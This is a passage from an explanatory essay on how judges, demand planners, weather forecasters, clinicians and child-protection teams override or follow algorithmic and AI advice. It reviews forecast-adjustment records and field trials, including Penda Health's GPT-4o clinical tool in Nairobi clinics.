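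In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges systematically departed from the recommendations by showing leniency to young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. But age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so judges who set it aside lose much of the score's predictive value. The judges in the study also used the scores less over time.

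More trust in the score's accuracy would not necessarily change those sentences. A judge can fully believe that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence unjust. Leniency may lead to more crime, but that harm would result from a choice about punishment, not from discounting a prediction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier researchers may have overestimated judges' prediction errors by ignoring such conflicts between predicted risk and fair punishment.

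Rambachan and Ludwig's test allowed New York judges to treat defendants differently by race and by whether they were over 25. Five of the 25 judges still failed it. A preference for young defendants can't explain those failures, though it could explain a gap in an average comparison between judges and a model.

### Racial disparities

Both a score and the person who overrides it can treat racial groups differently. In a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that their model could reduce crime or detention while also narrowing racial disparities, so a more accurate system need not be less equal. The simulation did not account for judges applying the model's advice more strictly to one group than another.

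In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and nonwhite defendants who were equally likely to offend. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm would have produced. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer by this measure, though they didn't eliminate the gap, so there was no sign that low-skill judges had given up accuracy for fairness.

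Some harmful overrides mainly affected nonwhite defendants. After the unrelated violent arrests, their release rate fell by 10 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. In New York, the largest violations in Rambachan and Ludwig's test also mostly involved Black defendants. These violations could be wrongful releases or wrongful detentions, so they do not by themselves show that judges were harsher to Black defendants.

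Following the score more closely would not necessarily be fairer. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it. Based on screening records, child-welfare workers' overrides may have reduced disparities that the score alone would have produced. A family that has relied more on public services can have a longer official record than an equally safe family, and a screener who knows why the record is long can allow for that.

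## Company and weather-service records of adjusted forecasts

Companies that sell thousands of products usually start with a statistical demand forecast for each one, and employees called demand planners then change some of these forecasts. Sales are known whichever forecast a company used, so if the company keeps both forecasts, researchers can calculate the net override loss directly.

Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 units, a planner raises the forecast to 120, and the company sells 105. In units, the net override loss is:

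|adjusted forecast − sales| − |model's forecast − sales| = 15 − 5 = 10

The planner was right that sales would exceed the original forecast of 100 but raised it too far, to 120. An adjustment reduces the error only if sales end up closer to the new forecast than to the old one, which here means above 110.

The sales figures in these records can understate demand. If a shop stocks 105 units and runs out, it records sales of 105 even if customers wanted 120, so a forecast correctly adjusted to 120 would appear to be 15 units too high.

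### Adjustments at four companies

The best-known study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed results. The three manufacturers adjusted 61% to 92% of their monthly forecasts, usually after meetings of sales, marketing and production staff. The retailer adjusted about 9% of its weekly forecasts.

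The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales, before and after adjustment. The averages leave out the most extreme 2% of errors.

| Adjustments | Number | Average error | Median error | Made in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 51% |
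| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 21% |

Downward adjustments helped at both the manufacturers and the retailer. The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error, but some were so far off that they raised the average error by more than 10 points. Overall, the manufacturers' planners reduced the average error of the forecasts they changed by 3.6 points. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports this net gain to business readers.

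Fildes and Goodwin add that banning upward adjustments would have increased the gain to more than 20 points. That figure seems to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts the manufacturers' planners changed, the gain would have been about 9 points, more than double the actual gain.

Larger adjustments were more reliable. Among the larger half of the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward adjustments, the shares were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong.

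The retailer's upward adjustments look very inaccurate, but its planners were often estimating how much stock would be enough in all but the busiest weeks, rather than the most likely level of sales. A planner who expected to sell 500 units might enter 550 to avoid running out, and the researchers would count the extra 50 as an error if sales came to 500. The planners still caused a problem by calling these figures forecasts, because other managers could take them as estimates of likely sales. The planners had also never worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable.

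The planners' gains were partly due to weak models. All four companies used simple methods that project past sales forward, sometimes from only six months of data. At the retailer, using the previous week's sales as the forecast gave a smaller average error than either the model or the planners. Planners who can improve on a weak model may improve a better one much less.

### How the choice of error measure changes the result

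Percentage errors can make upward adjustments look worse than they are. Suppose a model forecasts 100 units for each of two months, and a planner raises both forecasts to 150. Sales are 50 in the first month and 200 in the second. The planner adds 50 units of error in the first month and removes 50 in the second, so total error is unchanged. But as a percentage of sales, the planner adds 100 points of error in the first month and removes only 25 in the second. The same distortion makes downward adjustments look better than they are.

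Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, examined this problem with 4,779 adjustments from one of the manufacturers, using a longer run of data. They recommend calculating a ratio for each product, *r*, which is the average error in units after adjustment divided by the average error before. If product *i* has *n*ᵢ forecasts, the overall result is a geometric mean:

average relative error = (*r*₁^*n*₁ × *r*₂^*n*₂ × …)^(1 / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …))

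A result below 1 means the adjustments helped. The geometric mean gives equal weight to proportional gains and losses. If planners halve the error on one product and double it on another, the ordinary average of the two ratios is 1.25, which would count as harm, while the geometric mean is 1.

| Measure | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments | All adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentage error (without the most extreme 2%) | 31.0% → 40.6% | 48.7% → 30.1% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
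| Median percentage error | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% | 25.0% → 20.0% |
| Average relative error (model = 1) | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

This company's planners increased the average percentage error overall but reduced the relative measure of error by about 10%. Even their upward adjustments slightly improved the relative measure. Downward adjustments did better on every measure, which supports that part of the 2009 findings. The claim that upward adjustments do serious damage is much less certain, at least for this manufacturer, where 53% of them reduced the error, compared with 66% of downward ones.

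The relative measure does not account for what each product is worth, so a planner who improves forecasts for many cheap products but worsens them for a few expensive ones could score well and still lose the company money.

### Planners and machine-learning forecasts

Planners' advantage is mostly smaller in newer datasets, which cover more companies and better models. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while large downward ones usually improved it. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the model lacked.

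In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European retailer in 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. According to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the researchers' university, planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, and only half of those changes helped. On average, the changes did not improve accuracy.

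One reason was that planners adjusted for weather and discounts that the AI system had already taken into account. If the system has raised its ice-cream forecast from 100 to 140 because of a heat wave, a planner who adds another 40 for the same heat wave will make the forecast worse. This resembles the mistake of the radiologists who treated an AI prediction as independent of the X-ray they had just read. But when planners knew something the system did not, such as a competitor's plans or a local event, their chance of improving the forecast rose above 70%.

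Planners choose which forecasts to change, so their results on those forecasts are weak evidence of how they would do on the rest. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,888 products to three levels of human involvement. A consumer-goods company sold the products through a Chinese online retailer. The machine-learning system forecast 873 products by itself. Planners could intervene at two main steps of the process for another 746 products, and at all six steps for the remaining 269.

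For products launched within the previous six months, human involvement made forecasts worse. This is surprising because a new product has little sales history for a model to learn from. For established products, forecasts 13 weeks ahead were best when people intervened at all six steps, while forecasts two weeks ahead were better when people intervened at two steps than at none or all six. Revilla and colleagues conclude that people improve forecasts most when demand is stable and the forecast is for a date far ahead. They analyzed only the final week of the 50-week experiment, in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting shopping, so the pattern may not hold in calmer periods.

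Earlier evidence on uncertainty is mixed. In the four-company data, adjustments helped more when sales were less erratic. But *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a 1992 study by Sanders and Ritzman in which warehouse planners matched a statistical forecast for steady products and beat it for highly variable ones. Perhaps planners beat the model on erratic sales only when they know what is causing the swings.

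Planners may also treat AI forecasts differently from older ones. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analyzed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI system. Planners corrected errors from both but reacted more strongly to errors from AI, even when the two performed equally well. McKinley and colleagues think this happens because people expect more from AI. As the system improved, planners made smaller adjustments, so they did not keep reacting to its early errors indefinitely. The stronger reactions are not necessarily harmful, since a forecast that is consistently too high may need a large correction.

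### Why planners make harmful adjustments

Optimism is the most common explanation. At the manufacturers, 66% of the forecasts that planners had raised turned out too high, compared with 46% of those they had lowered. If planners were only guessing badly, the two kinds of adjustment should have failed about equally often. Fildes and Goodwin think that planners are influenced by the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing, especially about promotions.

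Fildes and colleagues tested whether planners at the manufacturers had foreseen real increases in demand but expected them too early. If so, the next adjustment after one in the wrong direction should usually have been in the right direction. But a third of these next adjustments were also in the wrong direction, including 43% of the upward ones.

Some adjustments may serve mainly to show that the planner is working. The drug company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time, and planners often made changes too small to matter. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people change more of the forecasts they see early in a meeting and accept later ones once they feel they have done enough. This is only an anecdote, but a company could easily test it by changing the order in which it reviews products.

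Planners also read meaning into random movements. In meetings they studied the latest rise or fall in sales and often ignored older data. They could nearly always explain a change, for example by saying that customers had stocked up before a price increase, and the explanation made them more confident in their adjustment. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that some managers also changed forecasts to please colleagues who wanted a smooth-looking fit to past sales.

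Planners sometimes rely too heavily on the model. Fildes and colleagues found this when they analyzed the manufacturers' adjusted forecasts, and they also found that planners had made too little use of their own recent errors. In Goodwin and Fildes's laboratory study, by contrast, people ignored the statistical forecast during promotions.

Planners do sometimes have valuable knowledge. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) cites a 2013 study in which adjustments improved forecasts for promotions, particularly when the model did not allow for them. But real knowledge is not enough if planners apply it too strongly. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in the web appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), set out the condition. Leaving aside any consistent bias, and counting an error as the forecast minus demand,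 adjustments change the variance of the errors by:

variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the model's errors

Useful adjustments lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, so they have a negative covariance with the original forecast's error (forecast minus outcome). They reduce the variance of the final error only if this covariance is negative enough to outweigh the noise they add.

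Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 15, the planners' adjustments have one of 10, and the correlation between them is −0.3. The covariance is −45, so the adjustments increase the error variance by 100 − 90 = 10. The planners' adjustments tend to offset the model's errors, but they still make the forecasts worse overall. If the company halved every adjustment, the error variance would be 45 − 25 = 20 lower than with no adjustments.

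Correcting adjustments can work better than banning them. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted forecasts improved them. van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, describes research by Brau and colleagues in which a machine learned and corrected the bias in people's adjustments. The method beat ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and, in most cases, in real companies.

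Companies could also find out which reasons for adjusting forecasts are sound if they recorded them. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes having an AI agent revise forecasts and requiring it to support each change with evidence. Such a system would leave a better record, but it could use a planner's knowledge only if someone supplied it.

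### Weather forecasters and model guidance

Weather services keep similar records. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service see computer guidance called model output statistics, which uses past observations to turn a weather model's output into a forecast for a particular place. They then issue their own forecast.

Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, compared the service's forecasts with guidance from four models at 30 US locations between July and November 2003. They also averaged the four sets of guidance. The table shows the average error in degrees Fahrenheit.

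| Forecast | Forecasters | Best single set of guidance | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature, day 1 | 2.04 | 2.39 | 2.10 |
| Low temperature, day 2 | 2.26 | 2.30 | 2.10 |
| High temperature, day 2 | 2.51 | 2.90 | 2.52 |
| Low temperature, day 3 | 2.60 | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| All temperatures | 2.35 | 2.56 | 2.29 |
| After a change of at least 10°F in a day | 3.64 | 3.63 | 3.48 |

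The forecasters' overall error was 8% lower than that of the best single set of guidance. A simple average of all four sets did slightly better than the forecasters overall and on the chance of rain, though the forecasters were a little better at predicting the first day's high.

Baars and colleagues calculated the average themselves, so the forecasters had not necessarily seen and rejected it. The gap of 0.06°F between the forecasters and the average is therefore not strictly a net loss from overriding advice. The forecasters clearly used the guidance they had, because their errors rose and fell with the models' errors and they corrected part of the models' seasonal bias.

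Mass and Baars (2005), in *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, extended the comparison to a full year at 29 locations. The average of three models' forecasts matched or beat the forecasters almost everywhere, and a weighted average did better still. Forecasters did best on the first day and when temperatures were far from the seasonal normal. Unusual weather may be like Meehl's broken leg, a rare fact that justifies overriding a formula. A sudden change alone was not enough, because the average had beaten forecasters on days with large swings in the earlier study.

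Hurricane forecasters had a better record. The *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Franklin, 2006) found that the center's official forecasts of storm paths were consistently more accurate than the individual physics-based models and much of the guidance that combined several models. The center's specialists may have more room to improve on the guidance because they concentrate on a few storms at a time, while a local office forecasts ordinary weather every day.

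The guidance has continued to change. *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (Ruth, Glahn and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Weather Service began producing it on grids as well as for weather stations, to support a national digital forecast. AI weather models are now in use too. The results from 2003 to 2005 cannot show whether forecasters still improve on the best guidance. If AI models make different mistakes from physics-based ones, averaging the two would set a higher standard for forecasters to beat. Forecasters may still have the best chance of adding value in rare weather, for which AI models have few past examples.

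### From forecast error to harm

A forecast with a smaller error can still cost a business more. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the company stocks exactly as many units as it forecasts, and customers want 105. With the model's forecast of 100, it loses five sales. With the planner's forecast of 120, it has 15 units left over. If a lost sale costs $10 and a leftover unit costs $1, the model's forecast costs $50 and the planner's costs $15, which is 70% less even though the planner's error is three times as large. In this example, the planner's forecast costs less whenever a lost sale costs more than three times as much as a leftover unit.

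Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to forecast the most likely sales first and then allow separately for the cost of running out. Otherwise they may add the same safety margin twice, because reordering software is generally designed for unbiased forecasts and adds its own margin. If a planner expects to sell 100 units but enters 120 to be safe, the software may order 140.

*When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026) points out that a better forecast has no value if it does not change what anyone does. A company that can order only in pallets of 200 will buy the same amount whether the forecast is 100 or 120. In a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at a spare-parts retailer, merchants' overrides raised profit by an average of 4.92%, but changes in accuracy did not always lead to changes in profit.

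Adjusting forecasts also takes planners' time, even when the adjustments do no harm. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) describes a method that limits planners' involvement, with accuracy similar to that of traditional methods. In an online experiment, the method cut planning time by 38%.

The harm from an error in a public weather forecast depends on the decisions people base on the forecast. An extra error of 0.2°F hardly matters on a mild afternoon, but it could matter to a fruit grower deciding whether to protect a crop from frost. That decision depends on the overnight low, which forecasters predicted less accurately than the averaged guidance did. However, average errors do not show how often the forecasters or the guidance missed a freeze, so they cannot be used to estimate crop damage.

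## Field trials that changed how far people followed the advice

Records can show that people lost accuracy or money by overriding advice, but not how much of that loss they would recover if persuaded to override less. People who come to trust a tool more will still override it sometimes, so the gain depends on how often the tool was right in the cases where they stop overriding it.

Hospital A in the earlier example had 200 overrides, and the tool was right in 130 of them. Suppose a training course halves the number of overrides. If clinicians drop 100 overrides at random, the tool will be right in about 65 of those cases, and the hospital will gain about 30 correct decisions. But clinicians may mainly drop the overrides they felt unsure about. If the tool was right in only 45 of those 100 cases, the hospital will lose 10 correct decisions, even though its overrides did harm on average.

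Field trials avoid this guesswork by randomly varying whether people see the advice, whether they may override it, or how much they trust it, and then measuring the results. Most trials have varied access to advice or freedom to override it, but arguing for more trust requires evidence about the effects of trust itself.

### Ignoring some of the merchants' overrides

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, directly measured the net loss from overriding algorithmic advice at an American car-parts retailer. The company's tool used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to identify products that were not worth their shelf space. Merchants, who decided what the stores stocked, rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the products.

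For 12 months, the company ignored the merchants' overrides of the tool in some randomly chosen stores, about 15% for each product, and carried them out in the rest. This let it compare stores that kept a disputed product with stores that dropped it.

The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average, but they raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account from Kushwaha's university, George Mason. The tool had little sales history for new parts, but merchants could ask suppliers what car dealers were buying. Dealers handle repairs under warranty, so they need new parts before other shops do. The merchants' overrides lost money on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

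Suppose the company would earn $100 in profit by always following the tool, with $10 of it coming from new products. Letting merchants override the tool on every product would reduce the total to about $94, but letting them override it only on new products would raise it to about $102. The company did not test overrides limited to new products in this trial.

The trial changed merchants' power to override the tool, not their trust in it. Merchants who came to trust it more might also have stopped overriding it on new parts, where their overrides had helped. The tool recommended only removals, so the trial could not test cases where merchants wanted to drop a product that an algorithm would keep.

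Letting merchants override the algorithm had the opposite effect in the later spare-parts trial, where it raised profit by 4.92%. The merchants adjusted the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm instead of rejecting its final recommendations. Kesavan and colleagues compared this arrangement with full automation across 17,476 products. About 97% of the merchants' gain came from the 20% of products that had earned the most the previous year. Automation earned more in three of the less profitable tenths of products, though one of these differences could be due to chance.

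The merchants changed about four in five forecasts for established products, whether or not the product earned much. But their changes reduced forecast errors only for the more profitable half of the products. They may have thought harder when more money was at stake. If so, a company could gain by automating forecasts for the less profitable products and leaving merchants more time for the rest.

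### An alert that was hard to override

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly unavoidable alert for prescribers who ordered warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The alert reduced orders for the combination, but it also delayed treatment that some patients needed, and the trial ended early because of these delays.

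A hospital that counted only canceled orders would have considered the alert a success. Reviews of overridden alerts also miss harm to patients who went without the drug, because they cover only patients who received it.

This trial restricted what prescribers could do without trying to change how much they trusted the alerts. The delays are strong evidence against making such alerts unavoidable, but weaker evidence against persuading prescribers to take them seriously, because a doctor who trusts an alert can still override it when a patient urgently needs the drug.

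### Warnings about kidneys and hearts

Other medical trials warned doctors about some patients but not others, and left the doctors free to ignore the warnings. Hospital software can detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from changes in a blood test. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested such an alert at six US hospitals and found widely differing results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that patients at the non-teaching hospitals died at a higher rate with the alerts than with usual care.

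Results for one type of hospital can arise by chance, especially when a trial compares several groups. But other randomized trials have also been disappointing. *Automated Electronic Alert* notes that 7 of 10 non-randomized studies reported better patient outcomes, while three randomized trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. In the non-randomized studies, care may have improved for other reasons when the hospitals introduced the alerts.

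*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Doctors responded to the alerts by consulting kidney specialists more often, using more dialysis and giving fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys. Kidney injury worsened in fewer patients, but the risk of death was no lower. An alert that only reports an injury leaves the doctor to find the cause and choose a treatment, so paying more attention to it may not save lives.

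An alert based on electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity, had better results. Lin and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that used these tracings to identify patients at high risk of death. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the trial included 15,965 patients treated by 39 physicians. Physicians received the AI report for randomly chosen patients, with a warning if the risk was high.

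Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. If the two groups were equal in size, the true difference is probably between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points. The reduction was mainly among patients the system classed as high risk, as we would expect if the warnings caused it. Their death rate was about 31% lower with the warnings (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%).

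*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart problems with the warnings and 2.4% without them. A warning is unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten such deaths, so chance or differences in how doctors recorded the cause of death may explain part of the gap. The review also notes that several of the researchers had financial interests in the system.

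This trial measured the benefit of giving physicians access to the warnings, whether or not they followed them. Physicians might have saved more patients by following more of the warnings, but the trial can't show how many more.

Warnings may help most when the doctor knows what to do next. In another 2024 trial by Lin and colleagues, with 43,234 patients, an AI system alerted doctors to a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The median time from arrival in the emergency department to the reopening of the blocked artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes.

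Giving doctors an AI result does not always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a trial of a tool for detecting weak pumping of the heart. About 17% of hospital patients had a heart ultrasound in both the group whose doctors had the tool and the group whose doctors did not, and deaths did not differ significantly. The doctors may have discounted the results, or they may already have known which patients needed the test.

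### A risk score for child-protection teams

Child-protection workers in a Colorado county seem to have made better decisions with a risk score, although they did not follow it more closely. Grimon and Mills ran a trial there from November 2020 to March 2022 (*Better Together?*, 2025). Teams of about five met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score summarized the family's past contact with social services and did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard.

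The trial covered 4,681 children. When teams had access to the score, hospital admissions with injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them, so the evidence of a benefit is promising but not firm.

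Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the score, and seeing the score did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. But they seem to have chosen better with it. The children they decided not to investigate later had fewer of these hospital visits, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they did investigate, compared with 6% without the score. In their notes, teams also focused more on the household and recent changes in its circumstances. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

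Grimon and Mills then estimated whether workers should have followed the score more closely. Among children with the highest score, 20, whom teams did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Requiring teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 would therefore have added little, because teams that saw the score had already found most of the high-scoring children in danger.

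Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. The records show what happened to children on whom the workers and the score agreed. For children whom only the workers had chosen to investigate, they assumed that dropping the investigation would have done no harm, which favors the algorithm. For children whom only the score would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation. Even so, the algorithm alone would have done no better than workers with the score, unless an investigation had an implausibly large benefit. Relying on it would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children.

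The trial changed workers' access to advice but let them use it as they liked. They knew which facts the score included, which may have helped them notice what it missed. Similar information helped people in the online demand experiments. If managers had told the workers to trust and follow the score, they might have paid less attention to the allegation.

### An AI consultant in Kenyan clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues tested AI advice during about 39,600 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda Health, which runs the clinics, had used GPT-4o to build a tool called AI Consult. The tool read the patient's record as the clinician filled it in and returned a green, yellow or red response. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but could leave their plan unchanged.

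Penda randomly assigned clinicians in each clinic to work with or without the tool from late January to mid-April 2025. The analysis covers 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. The main results cover visits from March onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access.

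This amounts to one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. The median visit took about 3.4 minutes longer with the tool, so Penda's clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided. That time also helped prevent other kinds of errors.

The study did not show that patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond. The raters saw only written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may just reflect more thorough notes.

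OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The paper's authors include several OpenAI employees and Penda staff. Random assignment and blind ratings reduce the risk of bias, but a trial by researchers with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

### Warnings that clinicians left unresolved

Korom and colleagues also ran the tool silently for clinicians without access, to see which warnings they would have received. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning still in place, so clinicians who could see the warnings were resolving few more of the problems than those who could not. Penda's staff checked the red warnings and found them generally sound.

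The physicians' ratings support that judgment for some warnings but not others. The table shows how often the physicians found an error, grouped by the tool's last response in that part of the visit. It includes visits in which the clinician never saw the response.

| Type of decision | Errors after a red response | Errors after a green response |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 33% | 15% |
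| Ordering tests | 29% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 34% |

Clinicians would have used the warnings best by paying most attention to those about treatment. Red warnings about tests did not indicate errors, so encouraging clinicians to trust every red warning equally would have wasted some of their time.

Two patients died after visits in which the tool had produced red warnings. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have access to the tool. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. The tool had recommended rechecking the infant's breathing and giving oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw this advice, because early in the study red warnings did not appear reliably. The infant's death may therefore have resulted from a software problem rather than from the clinician discounting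 the advice.

### Encouraging people to follow advice

After the first month, Penda tried to get clinicians to act on more warnings. Colleagues who used the tool well coached the others, and Penda told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red response fell to 20% among clinicians with access to the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The next table compares the reduction in errors before and after this effort began, with 95% confidence intervals.

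| Type of decision | First month | Main study period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Ordering tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

These results fit the idea that clinicians benefited from heeding more warnings, but do not establish it. Penda offered the coaching to everyone with access to the tool, so no comparison group had the tool without the coaching. Penda had also made the tool faster and changed its instructions during the first month, and clinicians had gained practice. The increases for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance, by a rough calculation from the confidence intervals.

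The fashion retailer Zara also tried to increase managers' reliance on software that recommended clearance prices. The software had raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) attributes this partly to habit. Managers were used to setting prices to clear stock before the sale ended, whereas the software sometimes kept prices high to earn more revenue, even if some stock went unsold.

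Zara first added a measure of revenue performance to the screen, which had no clear effect. It later added the manager's own result from the same week of the previous year, so that managers could judge whether their current result was good. Before this second change, franchise managers followed 46.4% of recommendations. Afterward, that rate rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the rate among managers of countries where Zara owned the stores, and revenue performance also improved.

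Zara changed the screen for all managers at the same time, so other changes may explain some of these gains. Use of the software rose by 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed it least, and fell by 5 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this movement would happen by chance, because managers with unusually low or high rates in one season tend to be closer to average in the next. Seeing the revenue figures might also have helped managers set better prices even when they rejected the software's advice.

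Workers can become more willing to follow an algorithm's advice when the algorithm takes account of their own forecasts. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports this effect in a field experiment at a vending-machine business, where workers were reluctant to follow advice on which drinks to stock. Laboratory participants similarly preferred a model they could adjust. But using workers' forecasts also changes the advice, so any effect on sales would not come from trust alone.

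None of these trials raised users' trust without changing anything else and then measured the effect on patients, children or profits. Researchers would have to give everyone the same tool and the same freedom to override it, then try to raise trust in a randomly chosen group. They could then divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in recommendations followed to estimate the benefit of following each extra recommendation. This is the same calculation as for heart tests on different triage shifts.

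Suppose coached clinicians follow five more warnings per 100 visits than uncoached ones and make one fewer serious error. Each extra warning they follow then prevents 0.2 serious errors on average. That figure would be too high if the coaching also reminded clinicians to question patients more carefully, as Penda's might have, because that would help even if they never looked at the tool.
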